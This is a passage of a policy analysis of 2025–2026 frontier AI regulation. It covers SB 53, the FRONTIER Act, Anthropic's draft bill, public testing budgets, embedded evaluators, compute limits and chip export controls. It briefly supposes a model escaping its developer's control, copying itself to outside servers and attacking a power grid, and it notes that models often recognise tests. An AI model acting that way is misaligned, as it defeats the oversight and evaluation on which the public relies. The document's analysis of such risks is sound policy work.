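Opposition is even harder to interpret. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, critics of SB 1047 had warned about liability, and when SB 53 dropped liability they complained about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. If a group opposes both the strong bill and the weak one, we can't infer from its opposition which one is costly. Requests for specific changes are better evidence. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or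 a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already accepted the Code, which requires a safety framework but not its full publication. So the request would mainly have spared OpenAI SB 53's publication requirements, which it presumably minded.

A company's support for a rule is most informative when the rule requires more than companies already do. A Massachusetts proposal would require developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risks every four months, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic split from other technology companies over it. The split is better evidence of a willingness to accept costs than Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 was. But Anthropic already works with outside evaluators, so the extra cost would be smaller for it than for a company that has never used one.

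### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The federal debate in 2026 was over a costlier requirement, whether an official should be able to stop a model. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which added a federal veto, with two more sponsors from each party. The House referred it to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action.

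The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requires two kinds of outside check. A "large" developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. None of the American state laws compared earlier requires such a judgment. The organisation reports at least every six months to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer can't rewrite a bad report before the department sees it.

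Commerce would license these evaluators and could revoke a licence if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That gives evaluators a reason to be strict. But the developer chooses which licensed evaluator to hire, and the bill leaves rules about funding and conflicts of interest to Commerce. The bill also protects evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A developer would not automatically be fined for rejecting an evaluator's advice, although Commerce could write rules requiring corrective action.

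In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) had warned of "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the least demanding evaluator. It suggested exploring licences, a common industry fund to pay evaluators, and random assignment of the best ones. The October draft of its AI safety bill contained much less of this. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators could certify themselves.

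| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves evaluators | Perhaps a government licensing body | Commerce licenses those assessing very large developers | Nobody; evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Who pays them | Perhaps government or an industry fund | The developer hires them; Commerce writes conflict-of-interest rules | The developer may, if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
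| Who may stop a model | An agency, or a court at its request | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| On what showing | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, then a written finding | A foreseeable, imminent catastrophic risk, proved in court |
| When a judge is involved | Before the order, or afterwards in an emergency | After the order, up to 45 days later | Before the order |

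Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's leaked draft AI bill "pretty reasonable" and credited the company with going further than other developers. He thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though he found some improvements, including better access to information for evaluators. He argued that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer developers the least bothersome check at the lowest price. The blogger thezvi included his comments in a collection of reactions, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

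Mother Jones called the draft's threshold for a catastrophe alarming, a common criticism that also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same numbers. Anthropic took the threshold from Californian law. But the draft covers only catastrophes caused by biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that escape their developer's control, while the FRONTIER Act also covers those caused by chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

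The bigger difference is how quickly the government can act. Suppose an evaluator finds on a Friday night that a model has copied itself onto outside servers and is attacking a power grid. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could order the developer that night to stop using the model, effective on receipt. Violating the order could cost $10 million a day, about 9% of daily revenue for a developer earning $10 billion a quarter. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would first have to persuade a judge. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who read the text, objected that Commerce would have to explain why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer.

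Suppose there is no emergency and the president simply dislikes the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop its models for up to 45 days before any court could review the order, except on constitutional grounds. The developer could demand a hearing, but the Commerce Department would run it. If the order covered everything the developer sold, it would lose nearly $5 billion in revenue over 45 days.

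Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. LawAI, Bullock's institute, criticised the June action as an improvised use of legally doubtful powers that gave the company no due process. But the draft might not prevent a repeat. The June order was an export-control order, and although the draft bars other agencies from suspending a model, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said it would leave export controls in place.

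A law could address both concerns by letting an order take effect at once and making it lapse within days unless a judge upholds it. Anthropic's framework listed a very similar option. I think this approach is clearly better than either bill, and the company's fear of political abuse does not explain why its draft left it out.

Cimino replied to the critics within days, and thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces the reply. Cimino promised to rewrite the clause overriding state laws and said it was probably time to re-evaluate the risk threshold. He pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use and require a report when a model breaks containment and reaches outside systems. He also said Anthropic was still looking for ways to prevent evaluator shopping. He agreed that the bar for stopping a model must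 not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, but he still defended going through a court and offered only more dialogue. By 5 November the bill was still a private draft and one of several competing proposals, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture means that an industry steers regulation to its own advantage. Stigler thought this was the usual result. The economist Bruce Yandle added that such industries often have sincere allies. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans removed legal competitors. The R Street Institute applies this to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. It argues that large developers back burdensome rules because smaller rivals will struggle to comply.

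The laws enacted so far don't look like the work of bootleggers, meaning companies that back regulation because they profit from it. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act exempt smaller companies from their main duties, and Anthropic named that exemption as a reason to support SB 53. The FRONTIER Act covers somewhat smaller firms, but its burden is too small to keep a competitor out of the market. A developer at the bottom of its audited tier spends at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so a $1 million annual audit would add about 0.3% to its costs. The bootlegger theory also makes it odd that OpenAI's president gave $25 million to a group that fights such rules.

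The simpler theory that companies want weak rules explains more. It fits Leading the Future's spending, OpenAI's request to Newsom and a blueprint in which the government tests models but can't block them. It also fits some of Anthropic's conduct. Disagreements with Anthropic held up a bill that a bipartisan group of senators was close to proposing, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which cites Punchbowl. Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to stop models.

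Anthropic seems to want real duties for every developer, itself included, as long as it can see in advance what they require. It pushed for public disclosure of risks in the same negotiations, lobbied in 2025 against a federal bill to block state AI laws, and has given $40 million to a group that helps elect the legislators who wrote those laws. A company that wanted only weak rules would not have done these things. Anthropic does resist giving officials discretion to halt a model. That position may be sincere, but it would still spare Anthropic the requirement most likely to cost it billions.

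This is also an unusual case of regulatory capture because there are two AI-funded networks on opposite sides. Their rivalry gives legislators more choice than a united industry would, and safety campaigners now have a rich ally. The danger is that legislators will treat the most safety-minded developer's position as the strictest reasonable one. That did not happen in October, when Bullock, Calvin and Bores compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's own framework, found it weaker than both, and got a promise of revisions within a week.

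## Why is public testing capacity hard to fund?

The FRONTIER Act would give the US Commerce Department a lot of new technical work. The department already has a small center that tests frontier models, which the Biden administration founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and has since renamed it again to include "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

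Few people in Washington seem to think CAISI's budget is enough. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that CAISI could benefit from more resources, FedScoop (2026) reported. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, so company opposition doesn't seem to explain the small budget.

### Two votes and a yearly budget

Congress normally funds a federal programme in two steps. It first passes an authorisation, which creates a body or sets its tasks and may specify a sum for it. It then passes an appropriation, which lets the body spend money. Different committees write the two bills, and appropriators can give a body far less than its authorised sum.

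A draft bill in Congress would authorise $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance company, is therefore wrong to write that the bill would turn the center's budget into a "funded mandate". The center currently has money but no permanent basis in law, and bills to provide one had not passed by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

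A public testing body is much harder to sustain than a duty on companies, because its supporters need a majority every year to continue its funding. California's developers, by contrast, must publish their frameworks until opponents win a majority to repeal SB 53. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, describe the annual budget cycle for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that houses the center. In June 2026 Congress was still working on the 2027 budget while officials were already preparing the 2028 request, which has to pass through the Commerce Department and the White House budget office before Congress sees it.

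The center also competes with the rest of NIST for money. The White House asked Congress to raise the center's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in 2027 while cutting the total for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. NIST's other laboratory work would lose about $132 million. The House's version gave the laboratories slightly less than the White House had requested. Scientists who work on other measurements have their own defenders in Congress, and they can see how much funding they would lose to an increase for AI.

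Not all of the $28 million would go to safety. The request covers testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also studying Chinese models and promoting the adoption of American AI abroad. Including this other work may be the best way to get this administration to support a testing budget, but it gives a small staff several jobs.

Estimates of CAISI's current budget differ a little. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House ask for full funding, puts it at $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's AI work. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and considers even that too small for the center's tasks.

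### CalCompute and "upon appropriation"

California's SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but that section of the law takes effect "only upon an appropriation in a budget act, or other measure", according to the text CounselStack reproduces. As of spring 2026, the legislature had not appropriated any money, so the 14-member consortium meant to design the cluster could not form, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the funding. Developers' duties under the same law had already taken effect in January.

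The clause also creates a circular problem. The consortium's report, due on 1 January 2027, must estimate the cost of building and maintaining the cluster and suggest possible sources of funding. A cautious legislator might reasonably want those figures before voting for any money, but the consortium can't start on them without an appropriation. A small sum would be enough to begin, since the members can claim only their expenses. If the money never comes, missing the deadline won't break the law, because the deadline is in the same section, which stays inoperative without an appropriation.

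There is a decent argument for such clauses, because without one an agency can end up with a legal duty and no staff, and have to take people from other work. But the clause also lets legislators announce a public cluster without having voted to pay for it, as we would expect them to do under David Mayhew's theory of credit-claiming.

Enforcement needs money too. California's Department of Justice asked for $4.3 million in one-time and continuing funds for its work under SB 53, including about $250,000 a year for consultants, according to GovTech's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*. It planned to start hiring only after the funding was approved. The sum is modest, and the team it pays for could easily be smaller than a developer's legal department.

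### Budgets, staff and powers

The British and EU staff figures below come from the bodies themselves and date from 2025. The British budget is derived from AP's comparison and is close to the £66 million a year that the UK institute reports.

| Body | Money | Staff | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center (CAISI) | $10 million in fiscal 2026; $28 million requested for 2027 | No permanent director in November 2026 | None; tests models by agreement |
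| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | None; tests models by agreement |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125, many of them on research and industrial policy | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Perhaps the low millions a year for AI reports, by legislative analysts' 2025 estimate | 1,914 posts proposed for 2026–27, nearly all for other emergencies | Receives incident reports and risk summaries; cannot order tests |
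| California Department of Justice | $4.3 million requested for SB 53 | Hiring waits for the money | Can sue for fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's new office | Large developers pay its costs | The law takes effect in January 2027 | Can write rules and require more reports; cannot reject a model as dangerous |

The 1,914 staff positions reported by the California Senate Budget Subcommittee No. 5 are mostly for work on wildfires, earthquakes and grants, so we can infer little from them about how many people will read AI reports.

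OpenAI alone spends far more than all of these bodies. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026), which implies spending of nearly $21 billion in three months. At that rate, OpenAI spends the US center's annual budget of $10 million in about an hour and the British institute's in about eight and a half hours. Testers don't need to match developers' spending, but $10 million is small even for testing. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a brief check of one system costs $300,000 to $600,000, so the US center's budget would buy 17 to 33 checks a year, with nothing left for research or for studying Chinese models. Continuous oversight of five developers, at several million dollars each, would cost more than the entire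 budget.

Salaries are another difficulty. The ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that, often partly in shares that have risen greatly in value. Some people take the pay cut anyway. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up Anthropic shares and moved across the country to run the center in April 2026. Officials pushed him out after four days. According to Tom's Hardware, White House staff had worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor resigned within months.

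The episode is worrying for any public tester, because most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one, or soon will. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists jobs its contributors have since taken. One writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Strict rules against such moves would protect a public tester's independence but leave it very few people to hire.

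Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks while government bodies verify their claims, and they say California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. So far the law relies much more on trust than on verification, because companies pay to document how they manage risks, while the state must find the money to check those documents.

New York avoided part of the problem by charging large developers for its office, so legislators don't have to take money from schools or roads to keep it open. The source of the money probably matters more than the amount, because frontier developers could easily afford to fund a large testing body.

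### Why Britain paid for testing without a law

In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on powerful AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Britain has never passed a frontier AI law, and the institute cannot force a company to hand over a model.

Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, argued in October 2023 that governments could hardly write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. On that reasoning, governments should fund tests before they regulate. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models when it won the 2024 election. It has kept the government's AI testing institute but has not passed the rules.

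Funding was also easier to find than in Washington. British ministers can pay for a new unit from their department's budget without a separate act to create it. A government with a majority in the House of Commons rarely loses a vote on spending, and spending reviews set budgets several years ahead, so the institute avoided much of the yearly contest over money. However, a minister who lost interest could close it almost as easily as it was set up.

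Companies had little reason to object to the institute. It could find dangerous flaws before a model's release, which is useful to the developer, but it could not delay the release. A binding British law would have been riskier, since most frontier developers are American and might have stopped sharing models or launched them late in Britain. The government was also about to host the first global AI safety summit, and a testing institute gave it something to present there.

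Britain spent heavily, by the standards of this field, on the option that cost companies almost nothing, which is evidence against the claim that governments pick whatever costs the treasury least. Judging by the British institute and New York's new office, governments seem more reluctant to stop a company than to spend money, though the EU is an exception.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

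The US government's access to models also depends on agreements with developers. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models could do if someone defeated the safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where specialists from other agencies can take part.

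President Trump added a separate three-step scheme on 2 June through an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model".
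2. A developer may ask the government whether its unreleased model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

The order does not oblige developers to take part, and one clause rules out reading it as authority for a compulsory licence. The order also depends on "the availability of appropriations", a routine condition in executive orders, which here means that the agencies must fund the testers from existing budgets unless Congress votes more money. Because the threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, the order would not cover a model that is poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens. The center would have to deal with such a model through its own agreements.

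If the agencies find during their 30 days that a model can break into hospital networks, they can warn the developer. Most developers would probably listen, but if one didn't, the order gives officials no power to stop the release. They would have to use some other authority, as the administration did with its June export-control order against Anthropic. Companies that remember this may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary test.

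The White House finalised the details of its testing framework in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. A shortage of money does not explain this well, because publishing a finished report costs very little. AP reports that a White House office recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Some critics fear that political staff will soften or bury findings, while others think the center might gain influence and funding from being closer to the president, and both could happen.

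On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on safety controls that calls for internal monitoring of models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In October a new federal Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

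These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. Learning what the auditor found is harder, because the auditor reports to the company's board. AP notes that the administration has not explained how it will monitor what the companies do. The government has in effect shifted the cost of testing to the companies, which also keep most of the information.

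### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now see much more of a developer's work than a government tester normally would. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given access much like its own employees' to six people from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. METR can publish its reports without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

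METR soon criticised its host, reporting in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a separate assessment that month, it estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That reason may well be sound, but the redaction seems too extensive to call "narrow", and readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the best evidence for it.

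OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. An assessor may refuse the delay, but one that hopes to be invited back has a reason to accommodate OpenAI.

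The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. American bank examiners work for the government, can demand a bank's records by law, and belong to agencies that can order the bank to change its practices. A bank cannot send them away, whereas AI companies can limit their evaluators' access or stop using them, as AP points out. METR is better placed to publish its findings, since bank examiners' reports are normally secret. Bank regulation also suggests a way to fund public testing. The federal regulator of national banks is funded mainly by fees from those banks instead of yearly appropriations, and can pay its staff more than the ordinary federal scale allows.

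Evaluators inside the companies could replace much of public testing. They can start quickly, and they see how a developer uses its models internally, which a 30-day test before release would largely miss. But they can assess only developers that invite them. METR now works inside two of the largest, so a mistake in its methods could affect the assessment of both. These evaluators also generally lack the classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that government specialists can bring to a test.

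Auditors' findings can go unused if no official can act on them. Even in Illinois, where audits are compulsory, somebody at a public agency has to understand an auditor's report well enough to notice what is missing. That takes far fewer people than testing every model, but it still requires permanent staff with technical training and a budget that continues from year to year.

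## Why are compute limits rarely adopted for safety, yet adopted for other reasons?

No major government limits how much computing power a developer may use out of concern that the resulting model could be dangerous. Yet the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in November 2026 voters in dozens of American communities backed limits on data centers, the buildings full of chips that train and run AI models. These restrictions cost some very rich companies a lot of money, so cost alone can't explain why governments avoid compute limits for safety.

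### How a compute limit would work

Suppose a government capped training runs at 10^25 operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A developer would reach the cap with 2,900 of these chips in 100 days, or with 29,000 in 10 days.

To enforce the cap, officials would need to know who owns the chips. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so tracking new ones from the factory is fairly easy, but millions are already in use. Officials would also need to know what each large group of chips was doing, which they could learn from cloud providers' records, counters built into the chips or inspections. A developer could split a run between several sites or say the chips were serving customers. The 2,900 chips in the example would draw only about 4 megawatts, including cooling, so inspectors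 couldn't find every illegal run by looking for enormous buildings. Someone would also need the power to shut a run down at once, because a fine months later wouldn't undo the training.

All this would take permanent expert staff, but companies would lose far more. *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to spend $745 billion on capital in 2026. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) cites the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that developers have signed $1 trillion in leases for data center expansion. A cap on training would remove much of the reason for buying chips, though they could still run existing models for customers, and the companies would still owe rent on the buildings. A cap would disrupt more investment the longer a government waits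 to adopt it.

A cap in one country also does less if developers elsewhere ignore it. Suppose the best Chinese developer is six months behind the Americans and the United States pauses for a year. If the Chinese developer keeps its pace, it ends the year six months ahead, and the world gets a dangerous model six months later than it would have. That delay may be valuable, but a legislator would have to defend the pause against the charge of handing the lead to China.

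Better algorithms also weaken a cap, because they let developers do more with the same number of operations. The study of a GPT-2-level cap found that many of these advances need little computing power, so a government would probably have to keep lowering its cap to prevent capabilities from growing.

### The thresholds already in law

The computing figures now in frontier AI laws are all thresholds. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the pattern by requiring developers to notify the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Developers also had to share the results of their safety tests on these models. Owners of clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second had to report them too. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in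 about 12 days.

President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized its proposed rule on quarterly reports.

The state laws and South Korea's law set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU's sets one of 10^25. A developer may still train a model a thousand times larger if it meets the duties that apply above the threshold. Legislators can therefore write a compute threshold into law without stopping any investment.

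### Bills to pause or ban advanced AI

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would use the EU's figure of 10^25 training operations as a limit. The bill would pause systems trained with more than that until a federal safety and review process was running, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). That would stop every frontier developer in the country.

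The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the rules could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", as the sponsors' press release calls it (reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*).

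A good argument for a pause is that it would work even if nobody could tell whether a given model was dangerous. Audits and tests can fail to show this, particularly now that models often recognise tests. Casar also objected to voluntary commitments that rest on each company's tolerance for risk, and said no other industry works that way. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

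The definition of superintelligence is a serious weakness, because a criminal law with 20-year sentences needs a much clearer boundary. The sponsors' one-page summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release uses a narrower definition, exceeding human performance across "most domains". Today's models already match skilled people at many tasks, so under the broader wording a prosecutor could argue that companies are selling superintelligence now.

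Other critics accept that superintelligence is dangerous but disagree with the bill's remedy. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a more measured approach. Some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to seek an agreement, but the pause would take effect whether or not one had been reached. Trump rejects the idea entirely. The day before the sponsors unveiled the bill, he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

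Several other proposals would stop something, though not always training.

- **The AI Data Center Moratorium Act.** Sanders introduced it in March 2026, and it would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI, according to the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Developers could keep training on the chips they already have, so it would take effect more slowly than a pause on training.
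- **The AI Risk Evaluation Act.** Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed it in September 2025. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no progress beyond its referral to committee. A developer of a model above 10^26 operations could not deploy it without taking part in a federal evaluation programme, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. The number is a threshold again, although the ban on unevaluated models is a costly requirement.
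- **The Human Control Over AI Act.** Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce this bill, which would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist, according to Crowell & Moring.
- **The AI Kill Switch Act.** Representative Ted Lieu's bill would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. It would not prevent anyone from building a larger model.

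None of these bills has become law, and any still pending will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Even if every Democrat backed a pause bill, which is unlikely, they would be four votes short of the 60 usually needed in the Senate. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

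### A treaty with numbers

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The ban's threshold is a hundredth of the American one and falls between common estimates of the compute used to train GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023). People could keep using existing models that were safe.

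The treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a smaller group could hardly break the main rule in secret. The treaty would also ban research that moves towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. This ban addresses the problem of better algorithms, but policing research is much harder than counting chips, and governments would have to monitor researchers as well as buildings.

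The draft treaty addresses foreign competition better than any national bill, because the two leading countries would stop together and each could check the other. MIRI's researchers think it would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but they concede that governments lack the political will and that improvements in AI could make the limits less effective. Capping training at the level of several years ago would also be extraordinarily costly for a country whose companies have signed $1 trillion in leases.

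### Export controls on AI chips

Limits on chip exports are the clearest case of a government restricting computing power at considerable cost to a powerful company. The American government restricts these exports mainly for national security, since advanced chips can help China's military as well as its AI developers, though it has changed the restrictions repeatedly.

| Date | Decision | Effect |
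|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues a rule limiting how many advanced chips most countries may buy | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for that market | Tighter |
| May 2025 | It drops Biden's rule days before companies would have had to comply | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | It allows H20 sales, then agrees to take 15% of the revenue | Looser |
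| December 2025 | It agrees to sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% share for the government | Looser |
| November 2026 | It acts against Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centers, and blacklists seven Southeast Asian companies | Tighter |

Nvidia expected the April 2025 decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump for months before the December reversal, according to Lau and colleagues. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. If all were as fast as the H200, together they could perform 10^26 operations in about three and a half days.

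The November tightening followed a scandal involving Huang and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer accused of helping China get restricted chips. Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China. Congress may go further with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which in its updated form would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The bill's bipartisan Senate version dates from April (LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026)). House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the year-end defense bill.

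Nvidia pays most of the cost of export controls on chips, while American AI developers pay very little and may gain because their Chinese rivals get fewer chips. Fear of China therefore strengthens the case for export controls, but is one of the main objections to a compute limit at home. Even so, one company with access to the president won large exceptions for about a year, so a national security argument does not guarantee that a costly rule will last.

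Export controls on chips probably slow China's developers but do not directly slow American ones. When chips are scarce, blocking sales to China may leave more for American buyers. Some safety advocates still value the controls, because having fewer strong rivals could make a later agreement easier. But the controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, which American officials could not track, and to distrust an American offer of joint limits on computing power.

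### What voters restricted in November 2026

Crowell & Moring wrote that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. The most careful count, in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), supports the slightly lower figure given earlier, 40 out of 41, with complete results from ten states.

Some totals are higher partly because sources count differently. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) counts communities, while Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy's figure of 21 measures in Ohio. The city of Wilmington voted on four plots of land, and counting each vote raises the total from 18 to 21. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports Ballotpedia's total of 46 restrictive results out of 47, which covers the whole year.

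About 40 votes went against data centers, but some of them rejected proposals to permit data centers, so it is a little misleading to say that voters passed over 40 new restrictions. In Wilmington, for example, voters rejected zoning changes that would have allowed data centers. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* (2026) describes a tracker that lists 33 measures to limit data centers and 13 to permit them, and 11 of those 13 were heading for defeat.

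The most common restriction on data centers caps a site's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Others pause new projects for a limited time, such as 180 days, or require voters to approve large ones. Urbana and Hubbard, both in Ohio, banned data centers outright, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. A measure in Kansas places a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

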